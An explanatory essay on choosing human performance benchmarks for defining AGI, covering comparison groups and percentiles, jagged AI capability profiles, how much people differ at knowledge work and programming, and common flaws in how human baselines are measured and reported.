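# Choosing human performance benchmarks as criteria for general AI

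## What does "as capable as a human" leave open?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive, rather than physical, tasks. Most definitions use human performance as the benchmark, but people's performance varies greatly, and the same person does better or worse depending on the time and tools available. Anyone testing a system against "a human" first has to specify which human, which tasks and what conditions.

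The term "AGI" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do nearly any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. The AI researchers who later made the term popular did not know of that paper. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. AI researcher Ben Goertzel was putting together a book with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for something better, and that Legg's suggestion was the least bad of the replies.

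The term "AGI" caught on because of dissatisfaction with AI research, much of which went into single tasks such as chess in the late 1990s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term was a way of getting back to the older goal of broadly capable machines. For that purpose, it only had to distinguish such machines from narrow programs, so nobody needed to specify how good they had to be or compared with whom.

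That gap became a practical problem once people started to ask whether AGI had arrived. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews nine existing definitions. One, from Legg and Goertzel, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper, which Legg co-wrote, notes that this definition, like many others, is ambiguous about "what tasks?" and "which people?".

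*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed resource budget. That is true of the phrase alone, but someone who specifies all three gets a testable criterion, even if others would have specified them differently.

### What a criterion has to state

There are five such parameters:

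- the comparison group, meaning the set of people whose performance the system has to match
- the threshold, meaning the point in that group's range the system has to reach, such as the median or the 90th percentile
- the range of tasks that count
- the rule for combining tasks: whether the system must reach the threshold on every task, on most of them, or on average
- the conditions, which include time, tools, prior training and the number of attempts

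Ordinary claims about AI leave most of these out. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the claim "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" omits at least three: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the test allows. The word "average" does suggest a threshold, but the threshold means little until we know which group is being averaged.

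### A percentile of which group?

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of a group, and one at the median, or 50th percentile, does better than half. A percentile is meaningless unless the group is specified, and proposals differ on which group to use. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, since employers hire people who specialise in the job.

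For a rare skill the two approaches can come apart completely. Suppose 5% of adults have some skill, and that those adults are also the best 5% at the task. Take 1,000 adults, of whom 50 have the skill. A system at the 97th percentile of all adults beats 970 of them: the 950 who lack the skill, and 20 of the 50 who have it. Among the skilled it therefore stands at the 40th percentile:

(0.97 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.4

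So "better than almost everyone" and "below the typical practitioner" can both accurately describe the same result. If a share *s* of adults has the skill and a system is at percentile *p* of all adults (written as a fraction), its percentile among the skilled is (*p* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*. A negative value means every skilled person beats the system.

| Share of adults with the skill | A system at the 97th percentile of all adults, ranked among the skilled | All-adult percentile equal to the skilled median | All-adult percentile equal to the skilled 90th percentile |
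|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94th | 75th | 95th |
| 20% | 85th | 90th | 98th |
| 5% | 40th | 97.5th | 99.5th |
| 1% | below all of them | 99.5th | 99.9th |

For a skill that half of adults have, such as an everyday office task, the choice of group matters little, since the system beats 97% of all adults and 94% of those with the skill. For a profession that 1% of adults practise, the system still beats 97% of all adults but none of the professionals. These results assume that every skilled person outranks every unskilled one. If some amateurs beat some professionals, the formula can only underestimate the system's standing among professionals, because some of the 3% of adults who beat the system are then amateurs.

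The human comparison group can also change without anyone announcing it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores an AI by how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes moving the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, partly because one lucky run could set the baseline. This change and a looser cap on the score for each level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But the median covers only the players who completed the level. In one game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end, so the median for its last level is based on those two people.

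### Jagged profiles

AI systems have what researchers call a jagged profile, performing far above most people on some tasks and below most people on others. The range of tasks and the combining rule therefore matter much more than they would if the systems were about equally good at everything.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, outplays the typical person at one kind of on-screen puzzle but does worse than people at another. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This was in a software setup that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 125 visual puzzles modelled on CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. The solver clicks and drags on a screen, for instance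 to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, in about 33 seconds each. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, the best result of the 16 models tested. The size of that gap is partly due to how the puzzles were selected, since Ding and colleagues kept only those that people find easy.

No single person is equally good at everything, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. They measure this with z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the human average. Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. On a mathematics competition it scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual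 reasoning puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, a z-score of −1.02.

Whether that model performs at the level of the average human depends on the rule for combining its scores. It does under an averaging rule, because the mean of its two z-scores is 0.49. It does not under a rule that requires reaching the threshold on every task, and a "most tasks" rule is inconclusive because the model passed one task out of two. The two scores also use different comparison groups, since the mathematics average comes from people whom the paper treats as experts. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 and passes under all three rules. Two tasks are far too few to establish anything, and the paper offers them only to illustrate the method. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which does compute a single overall score, recommends publishing the whole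 profile alongside it.

The every-task rule is strict even when the threshold is only the human median, because few people are above the median at everything. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and one profile they describe is a system above the human median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,024 would fit that profile (a half multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the actual share should be higher. But even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only one in eleven.

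The loudest disagreements are about which tasks to include. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that there is still no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. His objection concerned a physical skill, not the proof, and most definitions of AGI leave physical skills out. Companies also describe the range of tasks differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes a Microsoft description that covers "all tasks", a Google one that covers "most cognitive tasks" and an OpenAI one that covers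 "most economically valuable work".

### Time, tools, training and attempts

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But it is not always clear what counts as the same. ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra in two software setups. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting. The second also preserved the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and the score at the same setting rose to 98.6%. The human testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code, but they could remember their previous moves, so one could argue that the second setup is the closer match to a person.

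The gap between people and a model can also depend on whether a criterion measures typical success or reliability across attempts. The *TuringSpace* figures above are averages over three versions of each puzzle. If a solver gets credit only for solving all three, people drop from 94.1% to 84.8% and GPT-6 Astra from 74.1% to 58.4%, which widens the gap from 20 points to about 26.

The phrase also leaves open how much of a person's training to count. LeCun counted 20 hours of practice for a teenager learning to drive, and a commenter replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. It is also unclear which tools the person may use. A reader of Todd's essay objected to any human yardstick because a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more again with mathematical software.

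The human level also rises as education and technology improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. To rule this out, the paper fixes a date for its human benchmarks. It places AGI at roughly the median of today's individuals and requires a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

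### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of AGI assigns a probability to an event, such as an 80% chance that AGI exists by a given date. Scoring the forecast requires checking afterwards whether the event happened. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that on the chosen date the best system performs every task that counts at the 97th percentile of all adults and the 40th percentile of skilled ones, like the system in the example above. If the criterion was the median adult, AGI has arrived and the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good. If it was the median skilled adult, AGI has not arrived and the forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. If nobody chose between the two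 criteria beforehand, the forecaster and a critic can each pick the one that suits them.

Experts who took part in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of AI systems with minds, complained that its definition of AGI was ambiguous. One read "almost all" as 99% of US jobs. Another noticed that "matches or outperforms" could mean that a system is able to do the work or that it is already doing it in the economy, and those events could be years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts. Its targets include a system that does most professions at least as well as a typical human and a system that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two people who agree about the pace of AI progress would give different dates if they had different targets in mind, and the average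 of their dates would not be a forecast of either target.

Better evidence alone does not settle whether a system is as capable as a human, because the answer also depends on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, applying five families of definitions to the same evidence. The claim was supported only under the definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under three other families, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed since.

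## How much do people differ at independent knowledge work?

People clearly differ at independent knowledge work, but nobody has measured by how much. The more they differ, the more it matters which people an AI system has to match. Independent knowledge work means taking an assignment from a brief to a finished result with little supervision, mainly by thinking and with a computer. For example, someone might spend a week finding out why a company is losing customers in one region and writing a report with recommendations. No large survey measures what share of adults could do that unaided. Such a survey would be expensive, since every participant would have to work for a week and someone qualified would have to judge each result.

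Researchers have tested large samples of adults on short problems, compared the output of people in the same job, and timed programmers on identical tasks.

### Problem solving among adults

The best data on adults in general come from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. According to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, the 2023 round covered 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries. The survey tests literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving", which the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines as achieving one's goals in a dynamic situation where no method of solution is immediately available. In one sample exercise, people plan a drive to take a child to school, buy groceries and get home by a set time, then revise the plan when obstacles appear.

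The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes tasks on its scale and gives the chance that people with different scores solve the tasks at each level. In the easiest task, people return something they bought online. The simulated website has five pages, one of which has a tab labelled "Returns", and the only thing to do on that page is tap a button. In a task at the top level, people steer a boat around islands to a harbour in varying wind, and they see the route only as the boat moves along it.

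| Level | Share of adults | Example task | Success rate at 200 points | At 250 points | At 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 7.7% | Return an online purchase | not given | not given | not given |
| 1 | 21.5% | Load three packages on a truck in an order that suits the deliveries | 62% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 38.5% | Pick the one of four travel options that meets a list of requirements | 23% | 66% | 93% |
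| 3 | 27.3% | Rework a mix of fertilisers after a new one becomes available | 14% | 39% | 73% |
| 4 | 5.0% | Steer the boat to the harbour | 22% | 37% | 55% |

The success rates are for all tasks at a level, not just the example. The shares are averages across OECD countries from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, which reports a mean score of 251 and a standard deviation of 47. If scores follow a bell curve, people with 200, 250 and 300 points are close to the 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles.

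The gap between two people depends on how hard the task is. On Level 1 tasks, someone at the 84th percentile succeeds 1.6 times as often as someone at the 16th. On Level 3 tasks, the ratio is about five. The ratio falls at Level 4, where even the stronger person fails almost half the time.

Adults differ more within countries than between them. The 90th and 10th percentiles within a country are on average 119 points apart, while the highest and lowest national averages are 58 points apart. Countries still differ a lot in how many adults score at the highest and lowest levels. In Finland 13% of adults reach Level 4, while in six countries, including Italy and Korea, fewer than 1% do. The share at Level 1 or below ranges from 11% in Japan to 56% in Chile.

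Adults with similar education still differ widely in skill, and the gap between education levels varies by country. In France, Germany, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, adults with tertiary education (university or similar) outscore those who did not finish upper secondary school by more than 76 points in problem solving. In Spain, Estonia and three other countries, the gap is under 40. In literacy, 61% of adults without upper secondary education score below Level 2, as do 30% of those who stopped after upper secondary school or a later non-tertiary course and 13% of those with a tertiary qualification, according to the OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*. People below Level 2 cannot reliably find and understand information in a long text with some distractions. The comparison group that Burnell and colleagues propose, adults with at least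 upper secondary education, would still include many people below Level 2.

Level 3 is the first level at which people can pursue several goals at once and predict how a problem will develop, and the week-long report on lost customers requires both. Levels 3 and 4 together hold 32% of adults, so a reasonable guess is that at most a third of adults could complete an unfamiliar assignment of this kind. This is only a guess, because someone who scores at Level 2 on unfamiliar puzzles may do very well at work they have practised for 20 years, and plenty of people at Level 3 have never written a report.

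The survey's hard tasks are also not hard by office standards. In one numeracy task, test-takers see pilots' average flying hours and salaries at ten airlines and choose which of four types of graph displays the relationship between them. The OECD rates its difficulty at 496 on a 500-point scale, four standard deviations above the average adult. The literacy test has no tasks at its highest level, mainly because there wasn't enough testing time for very long sets of documents and goals that depend on one another. These features distinguish a week's work from a short exercise. Scores also depend on the language of the test. A British person living in France may do badly on the test in French but read very well at work in English.

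### Output among people in the same job

Employers' records cover much longer stretches of work, but only for people who got the job. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, measured the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of average output. They adjusted for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between workers, and for range restriction, which shrinks them because the data leave out people at the extremes, such as rejected applicants. The standard deviation was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. The figures were considerably larger for sales jobs, which they treated separately. Complexity here means how much information a job requires people to process, so independent knowledge work belongs near the top.

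To turn a standard deviation into a ratio between two workers, take a highly complex job in which the average worker produces 100 units a week. On a bell curve, the worker at the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the mean and the worker at the 16th percentile is one below it. They produce 148 and 52 units:

148 / 52 ≈ 2.8

A worker whose output is one standard deviation above the mean does in one week what takes a worker one standard deviation below it nearly three. If the standard deviation is *s*, written as a fraction of the mean, the ratio of their outputs is (1 + *s*) / (1 − *s*).

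| Job complexity | Standard deviation | Output at the 84th percentile | Output at the 16th percentile | Ratio on a bell curve | Ratio on a lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 119 | 81 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 32% | 132 | 68 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| High | 48% | 148 | 52 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The last column uses a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, because a bell curve for output itself can't be quite right for complex jobs. With a standard deviation of 48%, it implies that about 2% of workers produce less than nothing. The lognormal curve avoids this and has a longer upper tail. The choice makes little difference at the 16th and 84th percentiles, but a worker at the 99th percentile produces 2.1 times as much as the median worker on the bell curve and 2.9 times as much on the lognormal one. The shape of the distribution therefore matters for a criterion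 that requires AI to match the best workers, but has little effect on one that requires it to match the median worker.

Psychologists who study work have disagreed about how long the upper tail of performance is. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that individual performance follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme performers are far more common than on a bell curve. They used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured performance by counting results, such as articles, award nominations and election wins, rather than using supervisors' ratings, because organisations often instruct supervisors to rate along a bell curve.

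The largest of the five studies in "The Best and the Rest" (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields and counted each person's articles in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years. In agriculture, 460 people had ten or more articles, where a bell curve predicts about 35. Another of the studies found 64 people with more than ten Grammy nominations, where a bell curve predicts 5.

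*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) replied that such extreme results may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. It lists seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the shape of the distribution, including that it reflect behaviour, cover the full range of performers, apply to a fixed period and compare similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, Beck and colleagues found that a bell curve fitted better when the measure came closer to meeting these conditions.

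The study of researchers fails at least one of these conditions. It includes only people who published at least one article in a top journal, so it leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and most of those included published only one or two. The data on politicians also support the reply. The power law fitted better than the bell curve in 31 of 42 samples, and all 11 exceptions were snapshots of a single sitting legislature, so the shape seems to have depended on the counting method. The statistical test compared only these two curves, so it can show that the bell curve fits badly without showing that the power law fits well.

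Beck and colleagues are probably right that the amount people do in comparable conditions roughly follows a bell curve, and that is what matters for testing whether AI can do a week's assignment. But accumulated results, such as ten top articles or ten Grammy nominations, are very unequal, because they also depend on opportunity, reputation and earlier success.

### The "ten times" programmer

Programming is one of the few kinds of knowledge work in which researchers have repeatedly given many people the same assignment. It is also the source of the famous claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others.

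*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) was designed to compare programmers who debugged at a terminal with programmers who handed in their jobs and waited two hours for the results, but it also recorded large differences between individuals. Twelve professionals, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated equations and one that found the path through a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the equation program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the other measures, the ratio of worst to best ranged from 5 to 1 for program size to 26 to 1 for debugging the maze program.

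Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book about managing software projects, that the ratio between the best and worst performers averaged about 10 to 1, in a passage quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer's *The "10x engineer"*. Later accounts changed the comparison. For example, *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes estimates between 10 to 1 and 28 to 1 as comparing top performers with average ones, but the 28 was the ratio of the fastest person to the slowest.

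The 28 to 1 figure was also wrong. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, showed that it pooled people who had worked at a terminal with people who had waited for results. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also written in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, and leaving them out reduces the ratio to 9.5 to 1. Dickey (1981) had pointed out similar flaws in *Programmer variability*. For example, only eight of the twelve already knew the recommended language, and one group had 4.6 times as much experience with the computer system as the other.

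Prechelt's more general objection was that the ratio of the slowest to the fastest person grows with the number of people, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He suggested splitting a group into a slower and a faster half and comparing the median time in each. This gave a typical ratio of about 2 to 1 across 61 tasks and 614 people from many experiments. Comparing the slowest quarter with the fastest quarter gave 2 or 3 to 1. In a 1984 field study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister of 166 professional developers from 35 organisations, the ratio between the two halves was 1.9 to 1.

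These numbers agree well with the research on output. In Prechelt's data, the standard deviation of working time was typically about half the mean. Hunter and colleagues found a standard deviation of 48% of the mean for output in complex jobs. In a lognormal distribution with that spread, the median of the upper half is 1.85 times the median of the lower half.

Prechelt lists limits of the data. Most of the participants were students, and he thought professionals might differ more because their backgrounds are more varied. Everyone kept working until the task was complete and correct in only a few of the experiments, so some people saved time at the expense of quality. Times varied least for code review, probably because reviewers can stop whenever they like and differ in the quality of their reviews instead.

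Prechelt checked whether longer tasks produce larger differences between people, because the 1968 tasks were longer than most later ones. They did not, and if anything the differences were smaller on longer tasks. But the tasks in the data mostly took between a few minutes and a couple of working days, and each had a clear specification. People could easily differ more on a week-long assignment that leaves them to decide what to do.

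Later data show similar variation. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes an experiment in which the Java programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the median. It concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but that seems to be a mistake, because the measurements are hours. If so, the 3.7 ratio means that a slow programmer takes almost four times as long as a typical one, and it does not show how much faster a good one is.

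Construx's *Origins of 10X* still defends the tenfold claim, answering the critics citation by citation while admitting flaws in the 1968 experiment. Prechelt himself accepted that the corrected data support a difference of roughly ten times between the extremes of a small group. None of this evidence supports a tenfold difference between good programmers and average ones. Prechelt (2019) writes in *The Mythical 10x Programmer* that the answer depends on exactly what the question means.

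### The same person on different tasks

All these ratios are calculated as if each person's performance were fixed, but the same person may be quick on one task and slow on the next. Timing each person once mixes differences between people with differences in one person's speed from task to task.

The Software Engineering Institute's study could separate differences between programmers from variation in each programmer's own work, because it had data on ten programming assignments. According to *The Myth of the Myth of the 10x Programmer*, it measured the time, lines of code and number of defects for each assignment, and concluded that people greatly exaggerate the scale and usefulness of the tenfold difference. As Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarises it, much of the variation came from a few very poor performers and from day-to-day changes in each person's productivity. Without these,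 the gap between top and ordinary performers was not that great. An earlier small study by Bill Curtis, on how long developers took to fix defects, also suggested that the same developer varied a lot from task to task.

Timing people once overstates how much they differ in general if any of the variation comes from the same people doing better or worse on different occasions. If working times follow a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of half the mean, as in Prechelt's data, and each person is timed once, the person at the 84th percentile takes 2.6 times as long as the person at the 16th. If half of the variance in the logarithm of time comes from differences between occasions, averaging each person over very many tasks would reduce that ratio to 1.95. The figure of half is my assumption, not a measurement.

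Variation within a person still matters for AI because it makes the every-task rule so strict. Both kinds of variation also appear in the working times that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, collects from skilled people.

The study's treatment of poor performers is harder to apply to definitions of AGI. An employer deciding whether to look for star programmers can reasonably exclude them, but they belong in a comparison group for AI, and removing them raises the human level that the AI has to reach.

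### Selection, training and effort

The ratios of two or three to one come from people who were already programmers or already had complex jobs. People choose occupations they expect to be good at, universities and employers turn many of them away, and some of those who struggle leave. So the spread among practitioners is smaller than the spread in the population.

How much less ability varies within a profession than among all adults depends on how closely entry follows ability. If ability follows a bell curve and exactly the top 20% of adults enter a profession, the standard deviation of ability among them is 47% of that among all adults. If the 20% are instead selected on something that has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the figure is 90%. Real professions probably lie somewhere between these cases. The correction for range restriction that Hunter and colleagues applied doesn't remove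 the problem, because such corrections usually estimate the spread among applicants, and most adults never apply.

Programmers may differ less in speed when their training is similar. In the 1968 data, the slower half of programmers took up to 7.2 times as long as the faster half, a far larger gap than in most later experiments. One explanation Prechelt offers is that programmers in the 1960s had very different educations, while most of the later participants had taken similar computer science courses.

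Differences in output do not come only from differences in ability. Training accounts for some of them, though its effect is hard to separate from that of selection. Among adults with tertiary education, those who studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics score 304 points in numeracy, and the others score 285. The OECD attributes the gap both to the numeracy these courses require and to the numeracy they teach. Motivation also affects output, so Beck and colleagues require that a measure of performance not be distorted by it. Job discretion, or how far workers decide for themselves what to do and how, may partly explain why the spread in output grows with job complexity. On an assembly line, the speed of the line limits how far one worker can outproduce another, whereas an analyst can lose a week by choosing the wrong question.

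An AI system has no career or salary to motivate it, so it isn't obvious which of these influences a human benchmark should include. A benchmark based on typical workplace output includes all of them, while one based on paid volunteers trying hard at a test excludes much of the variation in effort and usually sets a higher standard.

The ratios also leave out anyone who could not finish the task. Speed is a sensible way to compare consultants writing the report on lost customers, but comparing all adults first requires knowing who could produce a usable report. If my rough ceiling of a third is right, the median adult could not. Raising the threshold from the median to the 84th percentile of people in a complex job increases the required output by about half, but changing it from the median practitioner to the median adult could reduce the required output to zero.

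## How is a human baseline measured, and how does it go wrong?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test an AI system takes. To get one, researchers choose the people, give them and the AI the same task under the same conditions, motivate the people to try, score both sides alike, and report how uncertain the result is. Researchers have made mistakes at every step. A 2025 review led by Kevin Wei, cited in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), found small samples of easily recruited people, different questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

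Many of the best-documented mistakes come from SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests from 2019. By 2023 the leading AI systems outscored people on six of the ten, and many observers called this superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from. The AI systems from 2023 are long obsolete, but some tests from 2026 have similar problems.

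### Choosing the people

The "human" score for six of the SuperGLUE tasks comes only from crowdworkers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round. That may be a reasonable comparison group, but few readers would guess it from the label.

Human baselines are sometimes measured on only one or two people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim that a program beat humans at classifying images, based on a comparison with one person. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI agents, used two people per task. If researchers pick two people at random from a group, there is only a 50% chance that the group's median score lies between theirs. With seven people, there is a 98% chance that it lies between their lowest and highest scores.

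Dropping the people who fail also distorts a baseline. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, measuring length by the time people need. Its participants, recruited through professional networks, got 495 of 733 attempts right, and only those counted towards the human times. People who are slow on a problem are probably also more likely to get it wrong, so these times may be too short for a typical participant. The median on ARC-AGI-3 had the same flaw, since it covered only players who finished the level. METR's estimates of what AI agents can do also depend on how long its baseliners took.

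### Giving both sides the same test

On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test, while the AI systems answered all of it. In the worst case, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the total.

Humans and models may also be tested in different answer formats. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, has one version with a single correct answer and a harder version that requires picking all the correct answers from a list. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemistry and biology tests, so they added experts' scores to Google's chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin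 of error on the other three. But on the virology test the experts had taken the harder version and the model the easier one, so even with the experts' scores added, the chart made the model look better than it should.

The format also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

*GAIN* (2026) shows that people and models can be tested under matching conditions on short tasks. Each of its 1,200 scenarios requires a choice between following a rule, deviating from it or referring the decision to someone else. Seven people with work experience judged each scenario, following the same instructions as the models. The only difference was that people clicked buttons and models wrote their answers in a structured format.

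Matching is harder for long tasks, because people now use AI at work. The participants in *AppSci-Bench* had a soft limit of four hours per task and could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the competing AI agent used. The agent trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with people working without AI. The benchmark also compared each person with the average of three successful builds by the agent, so any failed builds didn't lower the agent's score.

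Even identical test conditions can favour people or models. Unlike models, people get tired and forget instructions, but they also bring years of experience that a specialised program lacks. Cowley and colleagues recommend listing these differences before designing the test, then limiting the ones that are unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a test of visual search shouldn't depend on how well people remember the instructions.

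### Getting people to try

Pay for the SuperGLUE baselines ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unpublished for one task. On that task, people got 18.2% of the yes/no judgments wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by paying people different amounts. Time pressure may also have lowered some scores. Workers on SQuAD, a well-known reading test, had a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each.

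Researchers can detect some lack of effort. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told people which answer to pick, to identify people who weren't reading. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to check whether people understand the task and whether the pay is fair.

### Scoring both sides alike

For most SuperGLUE tasks, several people answered each question and the majority answer counted as the human answer. This measures a committee. Suppose five people are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

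10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five people each score 80% on two-choice questions and their errors are independent, their majority vote scores about 94%. Real people often get the same questions wrong, so the actual gain is smaller. The human baseline for SuperGLUE's task on the meaning of words in context is instead an average of individual scores, which came to 80%. The human scores for different tasks therefore measure different things, even though they appear in one row of the results table.

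SQuAD's first version understated human performance. The researchers scored one person's answer against other people's answers to the same question, so any disagreement counted as a human error.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. One SuperGLUE passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A careful reader is marked wrong here, and an AI system trained on similar questions may outscore that reader by learning the quirks of the key.

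### Reporting the uncertainty

People scored 89.0% on their 100 BoolQ questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the full test. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The human score could easily be six points higher or lower with different questions, so a lead of 3.4 points doesn't establish that the system was better. The six-point margin would be wider if it also included the variation from testing different people.

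*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what AI companies should publish about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five of the items concern baselines.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
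| Their scores | Summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, and the reason for choosing those statistics |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated them, and how long a typical question took |
| No baseline: why not | A brief justification | Details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: what instead | Another way to interpret the AI's score | Why that is a valid comparison, and its main uncertainties |

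Companies should also disclose likely bias in recruitment and any important difference between the test given to people and the one given to the AI. STREAM covers how a baseline is reported, not how good it is, so a company could get full credit for a poor baseline that it described honestly.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the checklist existed. For the virology test, Google's report included a margin of error but no human score. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 included human scores but no margin of error. None of the three included enough information for a reader to tell whether the gap between the model and the experts was more than chance.

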